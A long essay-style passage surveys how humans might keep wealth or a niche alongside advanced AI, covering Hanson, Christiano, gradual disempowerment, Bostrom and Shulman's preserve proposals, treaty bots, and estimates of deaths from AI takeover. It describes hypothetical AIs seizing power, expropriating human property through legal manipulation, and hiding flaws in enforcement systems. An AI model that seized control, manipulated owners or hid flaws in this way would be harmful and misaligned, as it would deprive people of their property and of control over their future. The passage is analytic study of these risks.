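The outcomes in the lower rows could not happen on that timetable. If wealth kept pace with energy use, 44 doublings would take the economy from humanity's present consumption to the entire output of the Sun. Growth would then have to slow, because the nearest other star is more than four light years away. About 113 doublings would use up everything within reach, however long they took, and humans would still hold 16% of the wealth. For their share to fall to a billionth by then, they would have to consume about 16% of their wealth per doubling, so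 modest spending during rapid growth could not reduce it that far.

Most of the decline in humans' share comes from spending that rises with wealth. Someone who starts with $200,000 and spends 1% a month spends $2,000 in the first month, but more than $7 million a month a year later. If humans kept their spending at its original level instead, their share would settle at 49%. But if growth were so slow that the economy took a century to double, and humans still consumed 1% of their wealth every month, they would end the century with about a hundred-thousandth of what they started with, and little of the niche would remain.

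### Shared law or shared values

In his 2009 essay *Prefer Law to Values*, Hanson argues that people should care much more about law than about the values of the minds that will do all this work. Most of his students wanted weak robots that would stay below humans in status, while a workshop of experts accepted powerful robots but insisted on giving them the right values. Hanson thinks both groups had the wrong priorities. He compares the choice to emigration. People who had to emigrate would want a country where others valued their skills, where good things were cheap, and where they needn't fear thieves and killers. They wouldn't look for short, sickly citizens or choose a country from a survey of its citizens' values. Retirees would care less about whether others valued their skills, but they would still care just as much about being safe from crime.

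Hanson argues that once robots far surpass humans, humans will be in the position of retirees. If robots settle disputes with humans under the same law they use among themselves, human savings should buy "a comfortable if not central place" in a vast, rich universe. This is the niche standard, with shared law as the mechanism to support it.

The essay *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* replies that trade with the world economy is useful, but shared values could be worth far more. It would be far better if the minds running the economy wanted above all to please you. Hanson's case is stronger on feasibility. The philosopher David Chalmers had suggested that people should ideally build AIs with provably benign values, whose successors would provably have them too. Hanson's *Chalmers Reply #2* argues that this would take very strict control over every later generation, while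 contracts that pay the young to preserve particular loyalties have many successful precedents.

Law might protect the niche, but it does little to make the rest of the future worth having. One reader of the 2009 essay asked about robots that want to turn everything into paperclips. Such robots could respect all human property rights and still fill the other galaxies with paperclips. Hanson's tolerance of a wide range of values risks very little by the niche standard, but on a linear view it is an enormous gamble unless nearly all the values that robots might have would put resources to good use.

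### Could savers keep their share?

In the growth example, humans' share of wealth shrinks because they spend. The AI researcher Paul Christiano asked in 2014 whether people who saved everything could keep their share indefinitely. He starts from a model he admits is naive, in which today's resources produce tomorrow's, and whoever controls today's resources controls what they produce. Over time, the share held by those who spend shrinks relative to that of those who invest, until the most patient hold nearly everything and the shares stop changing.

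Christiano says "who", but what he really tracks is which values the resources serve, not which people hold them. The model fails badly as a description of history, mainly because people are the most important resource and nobody can reliably control the next generation of them. He gives four specific reasons and explains how machine intelligence could reverse each one:

| Why the owner of 1% of capital loses ground today | What machine intelligence could change |
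|---|---|
| Children don't reliably adopt their parents' values | Owners could set the values of new machines directly |
| Capital earns only about 30% of world income, and wages take most of the rest | The owner of 1% of capital also owns about 1% of the machine workers and collects their earnings |
| Governments tax or confiscate large fortunes | Machines that share the owner's values might gain political representation |
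| Owners die, and their managers have aims of their own | A machine with the owner's values could manage the fortune indefinitely |

If all four changes happened, someone who held 1% of the world's wealth soon after human-level AI arrived might keep that share for a very long time. Christiano calls this a "crystallization of influence" and considers it plausible but far from certain. By the share standard, it would make those first few years the most important in history.

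The first condition is the hardest to meet because owners must know how to give machines the values the owners want. If they fail, humans could keep their title to the wealth while machines used it for something else. Christiano raises this possibility himself, and warns that influence might pass to machines with alien values without any single catastrophe. Hanson's ems don't fit the second condition neatly, since they earn wages, and he expects wages to take a growing fraction of world income. But an em's wage barely exceeds the cost of running it, so much of the money would go to the hardware's owners, who could be human. Political representation for machines might also work against human owners if most of the machines that could vote served someone else.

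Economists have doubts about the underlying model. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht points out that capital can take over nearly all income only if its return permanently exceeds the losses from wear and obsolescence plus the return savers require for waiting. Rapid progress makes this harder because each new generation of machines reduces the value of the last, so a retired human couldn't simply buy a data centre and live on the rent. *Keeping capital is the challenge* adds that owners must be able to monitor and defend their holdings when AI can produce convincing, personalised falsehoods at almost no cost.

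Many people would have no property to defend. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, warn that people with little savings when AI takes their jobs could not support themselves afterwards. Humans could own half of everything even if most of them owned nothing. Christiano's model would preserve that inequality along with the balance between humans and machines, so a niche for everyone would need redistribution, either before the shares froze or continually afterwards.

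### The security of property

All of this assumes that stronger minds will keep honouring human property. In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, Hanson answers readers who expected robots to exterminate humans by comparing humans to today's retirees. Retirees produce very little, and everyone else could rob and kill them, yet nobody organises it. The conspiracy would be expensive, and its success would make the next one easier, so each conspirator would have to worry about becoming the next victim. The victims would also have friends and business partners everywhere, who would warn them and fight back. Hanson therefore advises people to let robots live, trade and borrow under ordinary law, and not to segregate or enslave them.

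Assadi, the guest on the AXRP episode, applies this argument to humans who have nothing to offer except what they own. He uses the example of Alaska, where property is worth roughly a trillion dollars. The other 49 states could amend the constitution and take it, but every owner in America would then fear for their own property and have less reason to work or invest. He also cites Russia after 1917, where the Bolsheviks confiscated almost all land and factories. Industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%.

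Filan replies that Alaskans and Russian peasants did useful work, whereas these humans would do none. AIs could adopt a simple rule of protecting everyone who produces something and robbing everyone who doesn't. Assadi answers that progress will continue, so today's advanced AI will one day be obsolete. It will then own savings and produce nothing, like the humans, so it has every reason to oppose a rule that lets others rob the unproductive. He asks why humans couldn't keep upgrading themselves forever if AIs could avoid obsolescence that way. Filan thinks AIs would be much easier to upgrade, because engineers can inspect and change them in ways they can't with a brain, though he accepts that this argument isn't conclusive.

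The Russian example does not test Assadi's claim very well. The Bolsheviks took property from the people who ran the economy, so the collapse shows little about what happens when a society robs outsiders whom it doesn't need. The Spanish seized the Aztecs' wealth and British settlers took Tasmania from its inhabitants, yet both kept property law among themselves. The strong's fear of being robbed next protects the weak only if the strong see them as members of the same legal order.

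*Might law save us from uncaring AI* examines this condition more closely. Its author at first thought Hanson's view unlikely but came to find it partly convincing. The danger of being punished for a failed conspiracy and the fear of setting a precedent both help keep law stable, and both would apply to any kind of mind. Compassion and conformity also help, but they might be peculiar to humans. The safety of retirees is therefore poor evidence that humans would be safe among AIs, since kindness may be what stops people from robbing retirees. The essay also warns against a sharp line between humans and AIs. If there were one, every AI would know which side the others were likely to join, and robbing the humans could pass for a special case that threatened nobody else. A wide range of robots and human-machine mixtures would blur the line.

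Sceptics consider this far too optimistic. Property is a record backed by force, and in this future the force would belong to AIs. They might respect one another's property under rules to which humans were never a party, much as people honour contracts but ignore the territory a dog has marked. They might also take human wealth legally, by persuading owners to sign it away or by setting a land tax that suits data centres but that nobody living in a flat could pay. These lawful routes are the most difficult for Hanson to answer, because he argues that conspirators would give themselves away by breaking the law, whereas a tax would look routine.

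The arguments for secure property work best when there are many AIs of different kinds, none sure of staying dominant. They do not apply to an AI that could overpower everyone else combined. Salib and Goldstein (2026) also think that present law makes matters worse. In their game-theoretic model, humans and AIs are in a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever one side does, the other does best by disabling or destroying it, even though both would prefer peace. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to own property, make contracts and go to court, so that each side has something to lose from conflict. Assadi notes that they expect AIs to still want human labour, for instance to maintain data centres. If that demand disappeared, peace would depend on AIs' fear of setting a precedent that could be used against them.

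Hanson is cautious about how long the arrangement could last. He observes that how long humans survive, like how long very slow retired ems survive, depends on how often em civilisation becomes unstable. A typical em runs about a thousand times faster than a person. If upheavals happen at the ems' pace, property law must last through a thousand years of em experience for each year of a human retirement.

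### Gradual disempowerment

Humans might also keep all their property but lose their influence. In 2025, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and colleagues called this process gradual disempowerment. In their version, it requires neither a plot by AIs nor a sudden leap in ability. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, summarises how it would work. In the economy, firms replace human workers and then human decision-makers. In culture, AIs produce more and more of what people read, watch and believe, and may exploit people's weaknesses. In politics, AI runs the state effectively, but citizens have no working means of taking part.

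Institutions have served people partly because they needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As that need fades, institutions can drift away from human interests, and each one that does makes the others harder to correct. For example, a government that depends on taxes from AI firms has less reason to listen to citizens who want to restrain those firms.

Two papers from 2026 develop parts of this argument. *Who's in Charge?*, a study of how people use AI models in practice, describes how important work could drift away from human values even while people still take part in it. Teams of humans and AIs might produce work that reflects human values less well than purely human work, yet outcompete it because they are more efficient. *Memetic Capture* argues that culture is the hardest area to defend. People notice when they lose a job or a vote, but culture shapes what they want, so they may experience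 a harmful change as a change in their own tastes. If so, asking the inhabitants of a niche whether they are content would not settle whether they are doing well. But the same reasoning could discredit any change of taste, including one that people would be right to welcome.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes survivors as permanently disempowered if they have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and have no realistic way of regaining it. They could be numerous and prosperous, and even retain formal authority. By that definition, the humans in the growth example might own a quarter of the economy and still be disempowered.

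The essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* disputes the economic step, on which much of the rest of the argument depends. Humans would stop earning wages, but some would still own capital, and capable AIs could invest it for them. If AIs earned no wages, all income would go to human owners. If AIs were paid, competition might push their pay down to subsistence, or governments could tax it at more than 50%. Rich humans would also be the main customers for culture, so they would have power over it no matter how much of it AIs produced. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies also seem unlikely to compete until they had all lost control, especially with truthful AI advisers warning them.

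The essay concludes that a small group of humans holding nearly all the power is the more likely danger. Its guess is that this, or a catastrophe caused by AIs that don't do what their makers want, is about ten times as likely as all humans losing power under AIs that do. Rule by a small group could score very well on the share standard, since humans would govern a large part of the future, but everyone else's niche would depend on the group's goodwill.

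The essay also presents a version of the original argument that its author finds more convincing than expected. In this version, about 20 leading AI companies compete, and deploying slightly unreliable AIs brings large advantages. People adopt ideologies that excuse this, and prefer AIs that don't tell them what they are losing. Those who object must use the same AIs to protect their wealth, or fall behind. Humans own the capital at the start but have less and less say over how it is used.

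*Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* (Kulveit, 2026) argues more broadly that economists who write about advanced AI tend to assume that the numbers will change but the basic structures will not. The scenario in which AIs invest on humans' behalf does assume that shares, companies and taxes will work much as they do now. But the objection applies to every forecast in this area, including Kulveit's own, because nobody knows which structures will survive.

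Jedlička objects that the gradual scenarios include only feedback loops that make matters worse, and leave out organised resistance. What people believe about AI can matter as much as what it does, just as a rumour can cause a run on a healthy bank. He expects the approach of very powerful AI to provoke movements, counter-movements and possibly serious conflict before the technology itself forces a change. Such resistance might preserve human influence while people still have leverage as workers and voters, but it could also destroy the orderly markets and courts that retired owners would depend on.

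## Setting aside a galaxy, or one part in ten thousand, for humans

Retired humans in Hanson's economy would hold whatever share their savings and the law left them. Bostrom has twice proposed deliberately reserving a share for humans, once alone and once with the researcher Carl Shulman. In both proposals, humans keep a small part of the universe and nearly all the rest goes to minds that can benefit much more from it. The argument for both is that the universe is so large that setting aside enough to satisfy humans would leave the other minds with almost as much as before.

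### The Milky Way preserve

The earlier proposal appears in *Superintelligence*, where Bostrom considers what goals to give a superintelligent AI. One option is to tell it to do whatever is morally right and let it work out what that is. Bostrom points out that this could kill everyone. Suppose hedonistic utilitarianism is true, so the right act is always the one that produces the greatest surplus of pleasure over suffering. The AI might then turn everything within reach into hedonium, which Bostrom describes in *Science AMA series*, an online question session, as matter organised in the best way for generating pleasure. This could mean computers running euphoric digital minds. Human brains produce pleasure less efficiently, so the AI would probably use their matter too.

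*Superintelligence odds and ends II* (Häggström, 2014) quotes and criticises a passage in which Bostrom would rather keep the Milky Way for humans and animals, while a hundred billion other galaxies are used to produce pleasure. In the Milky Way, they could build civilisations that last for billions of years, and people could develop into "beatific posthuman spirits". Bostrom admits that anyone who chooses this does not put moral permissibility above everything else, but he thinks such a person can still give morality great weight.

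Most of those hundred billion galaxies are out of reach. Armstrong and Sandberg's fastest probes could reach roughly 4 billion, so a one-galaxy preserve would take up one part in 4 billion of the reachable galaxies. That is 25 times the share Bostrom's figure implies, but still negligible. Even with the slowest probes, the share would be only one part in 116 million. The argument would fail if ships never got beyond the small group of galaxies around the Milky Way, because the Milky Way is one of the two largest in that group. The preserve would then have to shrink to something like a few solar systems to remain a negligible share.

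Whether this future succeeds by the share standard depends on whether the standard measures human control or human values. Humans would control almost nothing. But some humans are hedonists, and if people chose hedonium because they believed in hedonism, nearly all of the cosmos would reflect a human value. The future succeeds by the niche standard, provided that nobody ever takes the preserve away.

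Baum and Owe (2022), in *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, generalise the idea. They would preserve Earth and some region around it for existing life, and rearrange everything else to produce as much moral value as possible. They leave open how large the region should be, what happens inside it, and what counts as value outside it. In Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora* (1997), biological humans similarly keep Earth while bodiless minds run on hardware across the Solar System.

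### Minds that do more with less

The later proposal is about digital individuals with claims of their own. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue that people could eventually build super-beneficiaries, minds that turn resources into wellbeing far more efficiently than humans do. The idea goes back to the philosopher Robert Nozick, who in 1974 imagined a "utility monster" that gains more from every sacrifice than its victims lose. Maximizing total wellbeing seems to require sacrificing everyone to it, which Nozick thought counted against utilitarianism. The philosopher Derek Parfit found it hard to imagine one life millions of times better than the best human life, but he noted that it is easy to imagine many extra lives, and that enough of them would have a similar effect on the total.

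Copying could supply the extra lives, since anyone with enough hardware could copy a digital mind exactly. Digital minds might then outnumber humans within a fraction of a human lifetime. Mathers (2022), in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'*, objects that this doesn't make them super-beneficiaries. A huge population might have most of the world's wellbeing even if each member used as many resources as a human and got no more wellbeing from them.

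Digital minds' low energy needs bear on efficiency more directly. To illustrate, Shulman and Bostrom suppose that the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, so a digital mind would need 1/120 as much energy as a human. Mathers complains that they offer little evidence for such a saving. As a rough check, the figures used earlier give a similar ratio of 125, since humanity uses about 20 trillion watts, or 2,500 watts per person, and Newberry allots each digital person 20 watts. But nobody knows whether a computer could run a human-like mind on 20 watts.

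Digital minds could also think much faster than people. Computer chips run at millions of times the rate at which neurons fire, so a digital mind might live through thousands of years in one calendar year. If subjective time is what counts, it would get thousands of years of wellbeing. Extra speed takes extra hardware, at first roughly in proportion, so it doesn't make resources go further. But it lets one individual keep benefiting from more wealth well past the point where a human would have run out of ways to enjoy it.

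The last advantage is a wider range of pleasure. Hunger limits how much people enjoy food, and boredom dulls almost everything else. Designers could leave out such limits, and they might also create pleasures stronger than any human can feel. An animal that stays in a fire for a few seconds can lose all its remaining chances to reproduce, while no single meal or mating gains it nearly as much. Evolution may therefore have made the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures, and Shulman and Bostrom suggest that designers could make pleasures as intense as those pains. Mathers doubts both the benefit of removing limits and the possibility of stronger pleasures. A mind that never tires of a pleasure might get stuck repeating it, and so miss the balance of different things that a good life may need. He also suspects that the most intense pleasure possible may be equally intense in every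 mind.

Super-beneficiaries seem possible on other accounts of wellbeing too. If wellbeing consists of getting what one wants, a designer could build a mind whose only desire is that at least fourteen stars exist. Shulman and Bostrom add that it would be an odd coincidence if minds of human size and structure happened to be the most efficient at producing wellbeing.

In *Futures with Digital Minds*, a 2025 survey, experts estimated what share of all digital wellbeing will belong to minds with more than 1,000 times a human's capacity for it, ten years after the first digital mind. The median estimate was 7.5%, and the most common was zero. Some respondents saw no commercial reason to build such minds, or doubted that wellbeing grows in proportion to computing power. Others thought that utilitarians might build them deliberately, and that even a few would account for most of the total. These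 estimates cover only the first decade, so they show little about what a civilisation could build in a million years.

A technique that uses few resources to produce great happiness might also be used to produce great misery. In that case v(O), the value that other minds produce per unit of resources in the linear formula, would be a large negative number. Shulman and Bostrom therefore want any compromise to include measures against extremely bad lives, even if these measures leave humans somewhat worse off.

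### Three ways to divide the universe

Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies but give figures only for the third. The other figures in this table assume that super-beneficiaries are 1,000 times as efficient as humans and that humans die out if they get nothing.

| Policy | Value on the total view | Value from an ordinary human standpoint |
|---|---|---|
| A: everything to humans | 0.1% | 100% |
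| B: everything to super-beneficiaries | 100% | 0% |
| C: 99.99% to super-beneficiaries, 0.01% to humans | about 99.99% | perhaps over 90% |

On the total view, if v(H) is 1 and v(O) is 1,000, the formula gives policy B a value of 1,000 and policy C a value of 999.9001. The human share contributes 0.0001 of C's value.

C is neither side's favourite policy, but each side gives up little for protection against the policy it likes least. Suppose that without an agreement the future will be either A or B, and that p is the chance of B. Someone who holds the total view should prefer a guarantee of C unless p is above 99.99%. Someone who takes the human standpoint, and values C at 90%, should prefer it unless p is below 10%. If p is between 10% and 99.99%, both do better by agreeing to C, even if they still disagree about what matters.

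### What the 90% assumes

The second figure is weaker because, as Mathers points out, Shulman and Bostrom never explain how they reached it. He presumes they have diminishing returns in mind, meaning that further wealth hardly helps people who are already extremely rich.

How good a small share would be for humans, compared with having everything, depends heavily on how steeply returns diminish. The next table shows the results for different ways value could grow with resources. The last three rows use the earlier logarithmic illustration with different units. The last column is for the Milky Way alone, as one of 4 billion galaxies.

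| How value to humans grows with resources | 0.01% of everything | One galaxy |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 0.01% | 0.000000025% |
| With the square root | 1% | 0.0016% |
| With the logarithm, in units of the Sun's output | 81% | 53% |
| With the logarithm, in units of humanity's present energy use | 88% | 72% |
| With the logarithm, in units of one person's energy use | 91% | 78% |

Policy C gets near 90% only if value grows about as slowly as a logarithm or levels off at a ceiling. Even if value grows with the square root of resources, so that four times the resources bring only twice the value, policy C is a disaster for humans. For the Milky Way preserve to do as well, returns would have to diminish even more sharply, because it is only a 400,000th of the human share in policy C.

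The amounts per person make the 90% easier to believe. Policy C would give humanity 400,000 galaxies, or about five million stars for each of the eight billion people alive today. Policy A would give each person 50 billion stars, but it is hard to say what an ordinary person would do with the extra stars. The Milky Way alone would provide about a dozen stars per person.

But people in the preserve might not remain ordinary. Mathers recalls that Bostrom once suggested a technologically advanced society might invent new and expensive ways for humans to reach very high wellbeing. Someone who uploaded could pay to run faster, with returns that Shulman and Bostrom describe as close to linear at low speeds. Humans who wanted as many descendants as possible could use any number of galaxies. The methods that would create super-beneficiaries would let some humans become more like them, and one part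 in ten thousand could severely limit those humans.

*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) offers three other possible minimums, and Bostrom and Shulman say the case for each is weaker than for the one before. The first is a fantastically good life for everyone, including the option of becoming posthuman. The second is a quadrillionth of all accessible resources for each person, or about 400,000 stars. All eight billion people together would hold less than a hundred-thousandth of the total. The third is control by present humanity of a significant fraction, such as 10%. On the total view, this would lose about a tenth of all possible value, so nobody could defend it as a negligible loss.

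### The absolute loss

Häggström objects that the loss from the preserve should not be measured as a fraction. He imagines Bostrom finishing the AI's programming and choosing between hedonium everywhere and hedonium everywhere except in the Milky Way. The choice affects only the Milky Way, so the pleasure in other galaxies should have no bearing on it. Sparing the Milky Way might mean that 10^24 beings live well there when 10^45 could have lived even better. If hedonistic utilitarianism is true, that would be far worse than any crime in history. Häggström compares pointing to the other galaxies to excusing a murder because more than seven billion people are still alive.

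Bostrom's estimates from the same book imply an even larger loss, about 10^38 digital lives for each star and so about 10^49 for the Milky Way. Häggström shares Bostrom's preference for the preserve, but he doesn't see how anyone who acts on it can claim to give morality great weight.

He is right about a strict maximiser who alone controls the outcome, since that maximiser has no reason to spare anything. When nobody has that control, fractions matter because they determine how large a chance of getting everything a maximiser should give up for a guaranteed compromise. The case for policy C is strongest while the outcome is still open.

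Baum and Owe also see the preserve as insurance. An AI might misunderstand its instructions and fill the universe with something worthless, such as smiley faces, but Earth would keep its value if the preserve's boundary held. If successful hedonium is 1,000 times as good as human life, a strict maximiser would still convert the Milky Way unless the chance of success was below one in a thousand. The insurance appeals to people who value the first galaxy of flourishing life more than the four billionth.

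Doubt about the total view itself can also justify a split, depending on how people handle it. One method multiplies what is at stake on each theory by the probability that the theory is true. The total view then tends to outweigh the others even if it is unlikely, because a 1% chance that all 10^49 lives matter still counts as much as 10^47 lives. But Shulman and Bostrom think it more plausible that people should reserve something for existing humans even if they believe super-beneficiaries would probably make better use of it.

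Baum and Owe add a political reason for a preserve. People who fear for humanity and people who want to transform the cosmos might go to war over whether to build such technology, perhaps with nuclear weapons. A preserve could give both sides enough of what they want to avoid that war. Baum and Owe admit, though, that they cannot definitively refute someone who wants to convert everything.

### A theory on which the split is best

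On the total view, any share set aside for humans is a concession, however small. In *Group prioritarianism* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2024), Hong looks for a theory on which only wellbeing matters, but which still ranks a world with both humans and super-beneficiaries above one without humans.

Most existing theories fail this test. Suppose that the resources for one happy human could instead support ten super-beneficiaries, each with 100 times as much wellbeing. This exchange raises both total and average wellbeing, so it is an improvement according to theories that count either one. So is every repetition, including the one that replaces the last human. Prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to the worse off, doesn't avoid this result. If the value of each life is the square root of its wellbeing, and the human's wellbeing is 1, then the human contributes 1 and the ten replacements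 contribute 10 each, or 100 together.

Hong's solution is to take the square root of each group's total wellbeing instead of each individual's. If humans get a share x of all resources, super-beneficiaries get the rest, and super-beneficiaries are k times as efficient, then the value of the world is

V = √x + √(k × (1 − x))

This is highest when

x = 1 / (k + 1)

The best human share is about 0.1% if k is 1,000 and about 0.01% if k is 10,000. Hong notes that the second share matches the one in policy C, but the two matching figures both began as guesses, so neither confirms the other.

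Hong illustrates the appeal of this view with a choice between a reserve for the last 100 polar bears, each with 5 units of wellbeing, and a shopping centre that would give 1,000 people 1 extra unit each. The people would gain 1,000 units and the bears would lose only 500, yet many would save the bears. One could also explain this by the value of biodiversity in itself. Hong's theory explains it with wellbeing alone, because the polar bears as a group have so little of it.

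The size of the human share depends heavily on the curve. If super-beneficiaries were a billion times as efficient as humans, Hong's square-root curve would leave humans a billionth of everything, or about four galaxies. With a logarithmic curve, humans would get half, however efficient the super-beneficiaries were. The theory supports keeping some humans, but choosing between a small niche and half the cosmos requires an independent reason to prefer one curve.

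The theory also needs a way to decide which groups count. If all minds form one group, it reduces to the total view, and if each individual is a separate group, it becomes ordinary prioritarianism. Dividing a group could even create value without adding any wellbeing. One group with 1,000 units of wellbeing scores about 32, but two groups with 500 each score about 45 together.

To avoid this, Hong holds that nobody can rank worlds that contain different groups as better or worse. He welcomes the implication that people have no reason to create super-beneficiaries. A much harder implication to accept is that if an oppressor splits a population by mistreating part of it, nobody can rank the result as worse. Hong acknowledges this problem and accepts it to protect humanity.

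### Whether to create them at all

Person-affecting views give a more familiar reason not to create super-beneficiaries. On these views, failing to create a super-beneficiary doesn't wrong it, and any harm to people who already exist counts against creating it. Shulman and Bostrom reply that a strict version would give people today no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. Mathers thinks this reply confuses the claim that creating happy people is not good in itself with the claim that a good act must make some particular person better off. Someone can accept the first claim without the second, and climate policy is a problem only for the second.

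Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, argues that it is possible but wrong to create "post-persons", beings with a higher moral status than ordinary people. A benefit to a post-person would count for more than an equal benefit to an ordinary person, which distinguishes post-persons from super-beneficiaries, who get more benefit from the same resources. Agar rejects the philosopher Allen Buchanan's view that nothing can have a higher moral status than a person. He fears that post-persons could be morally justified in sacrificing ordinary people for significant benefits, even outside emergencies, and concludes that people should avoid anything that risks creating post-persons.

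Two replies accept that post-persons are possible but dispute the conclusion. Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, calls the danger a "meta-harm" because ordinary people would become more exposed to other harms. As his title indicates, he thinks compensation or greater benefits could make up for it. *Is Agar biased against 'post-persons'?*, a 2013 reply in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, objects that the argument favours ordinary people from the start. If post-persons have higher status, their good lives should count for a great deal too, at least for anyone who thinks that creating good lives is good.

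Agar could accept the charge and say that humans are entitled to favour humans. In *Humanity's End* (2010), he had already presented his objection to posthumans as a reason for humans at least, whatever other beings might think. This makes his position easier to defend but narrower, because it gives humans a reason to object without showing that the world would be worse. A guaranteed preserve might be the kind of compensation Douglas has in mind, but only if post-persons kept honouring the guarantee after they had grounds to claim the resources.

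### After the digital minds exist

Once super-beneficiaries exist, reasons not to create them lose most of their force. Others can then benefit or harm them, so their interests count even under a strict person-affecting view. A deal that looked fair when only humans were present to make it may come to look like theft from them.

Ordinary political principles could undo the set-aside without any utilitarian argument. Suppose a government pays eight billion humans a basic income of $20,000 a year, and a trillion digital minds then gain an equal claim on the same fund. Everyone would then get about $159 a year, which might be plenty for a digital mind, but a human would starve on it. Mathers replies that equal treatment doesn't require equal payments. Disabled people often get benefits that others do not, and few people call this unfair discrimination. If a human's needs cost 120 times as much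 as a digital mind's and payments follow need, each human would get about $9,800. But with 100 trillion digital minds, that would fall to $190, so payment according to need helps only if something limits the number of digital minds.

Voting raises the same problem. Eight billion humans would make up less than 1% of an electorate that included a trillion digital citizens. The digital majority would decide tax and property law, so it could abolish the preserve by normal democratic means.

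Shulman and Bostrom test rules for digital minds by asking what people would accept if humans were in the same position. If anyone could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, societies would surely limit this. Parents might have to put up money in advance for each child, or apply for a permit. If people could copy themselves, the law might make them share one vote with their copies. Similar rules for digital minds would therefore not necessarily be unfair discrimination.

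Rules like these limit numbers, but they don't justify giving each human so much. By Bostrom's figures, the five million stars each human gets under policy C could support about 5×10^35 digital people at once. Humanity's total share would be tiny, but humans would still have by far the most wealth per head in the universe. Digital people might have a strong complaint about fairness, but abolishing the human share would make them only about 0.01% richer as a population.

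The human share is also hard to defend as a privilege. Humans might claim it because they hold the power when the terms are agreed, but that argument would favour the digital minds once they became stronger. Humans could also claim a right to favour their own community, as states do when they spend more on their own citizens than on poorer foreigners. But a digital adviser or co-worker might be more involved in someone's life than a distant human stranger. Shulman and Bostrom also warn that people once used similar arguments to justify racial oppression.

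### Building minds that agree

A preserve would be much safer if most digital minds wanted it to exist. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds who support the arrangement and design their successors to support it too. They compare the humans who would benefit to other minorities that societies protect at some expense, such as the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British royal family.

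One objection is that the digital minds would agree only because someone made them that way. Parents try to teach their children loyalty, but many people would be appalled if parents edited a child's genes to guarantee it. Shulman and Bostrom see two differences between editing a child's genes and designing a digital mind. Parents could leave a child's natural inclinations alone, but a programmer has to give a digital mind some preferences, so may as well choose good ones. A child with engineered loyalty might also be torn between that loyalty and deeper desires, while a programmer might be able to build a digital mind without such a conflict.

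These differences show that designing a mind's preferences need not harm it. But the mind's agreement doesn't prove that the terms are fair, because the same methods could produce agreement to almost anything. Bostrom and Shulman acknowledge part of this in their later work. They hold that informed consent does not reliably protect an AI if someone engineered the consent, and that people should try not to build minds that will probably suffer, even ones that would endorse having been made. Policy C is easier to defend than building such minds, since its digital minds would have excellent lives and nearly all the resources. Their makers would still need to show that the terms were acceptable without relying on the minds' consent.

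Giving an AI a special regard for humans could also go wrong. *Absolutist AI*, a 2023 paper on constraining AI, considers training a system to act as if some group of humans were worth more than any number of super-beneficiaries. A capable system might look for a reason why those humans were worth more. If it decided the reason was human DNA, it might replace people with creatures that carried the DNA but felt nothing.

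Bostrom and Shulman suggest another safeguard, treaty bots, which are AIs built to enforce an agreement permanently. Exact copying could keep their commitment from changing. Bostrom and Shulman note that such machines could protect minority rights but could also keep a tyrant in power. Both sides would also have to trust the design. If they built a treaty bot together, the more capable side might hide a flaw that the other could not detect. The less capable side could design it alone and let the other side inspect it, but this works only if the less capable side can build one good enough for the task. Humans would be the less capable side, so they would probably have to settle the terms while they could still build an enforcer that stronger minds could not defeat.

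## An AI takeover that leaves humans alive

A treaty bot can protect a human share only if humans reach an agreement while they still have bargaining power. In an AI takeover, AI systems seize control against human wishes and without an agreement, and whether humans survive depends on those systems' goals.

AI takeover and human extinction need separate arguments, though people often talk about them as one event. Bales points out in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that showing how AIs might gain vast power does not show that humans would lose theirs. Showing that disempowered humans would also die out requires a further argument.

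In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, 2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates how many people would die if AIs took over. He counts an event as a takeover only if AIs that flagrantly defy their developers' intentions end up with effectively all power, and he excludes cases where they bought that power from humans in deals they mostly kept. His estimate therefore doesn't cover humans slowly losing influence in an orderly market.

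### The price of keeping humans alive

Even AIs that aren't hostile to humans could kill them as a side effect of growth. Industrial expansion at full speed might boil the oceans, strip the biosphere for material or dismantle the planet. Keeping people alive would require a delay, which Greenblatt thinks would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year. AIs could expand as fast as they liked until they had enough industry to build shelters, pause while they moved people in, and then continue.

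He estimates the loss at well under a billionth of the resources AIs could eventually reach, which is consistent with Ord's figures. If each year of delay loses about one part in five billion, a month loses about one part in 60 billion, which is a quarter of a galaxy, or some 25 billion stars. Letting humans keep the Sun afterwards adds one more star to that loss.

The resources AIs would need depend on what they preserve. The least demanding option Greenblatt considers is to scan people's brains and keep them as uploads, which might take a trillionth of all resources. Keeping bodies alive in shelters would take more, and keeping the Earth itself habitable would take more still, though he thinks even that would need less than a billionth. Vladimir Nesov mentions a method that needs even less in the discussion of his essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*. AIs could let everyone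 now alive die and restart humanity later from genetic data and internet archives, and the future of humanity, as Nesov defines it, would continue.

By the niche standard, leaving humans a living planet is much better than leaving them a crowded shelter, which is a poor place to live. But the difference in resources between the two is small compared with what AIs would own.

Christiano similarly estimates that AIs would gain between a trillionth and a billionth more resources by killing everyone. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and he thinks most societies would spend far more than that to protect the environment, avoid killing strangers, or respect gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

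### Why a low price is not enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), accepts that sparing Earth would take only a tiny share of superintelligent AIs' resources, but denies that this means they would do it. In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), he imagines AIs surrounding the Sun with solar collectors. Earth receives about 4.5×10^-10 of the Sun's light, so leaving a gap to keep it lit would mean giving up that fraction of their energy. He compares this to asking a man with $170 billion for $77, the same fraction of his fortune. The man could easily afford to send it, but he would do so only if he wanted to, not just because he is rich.

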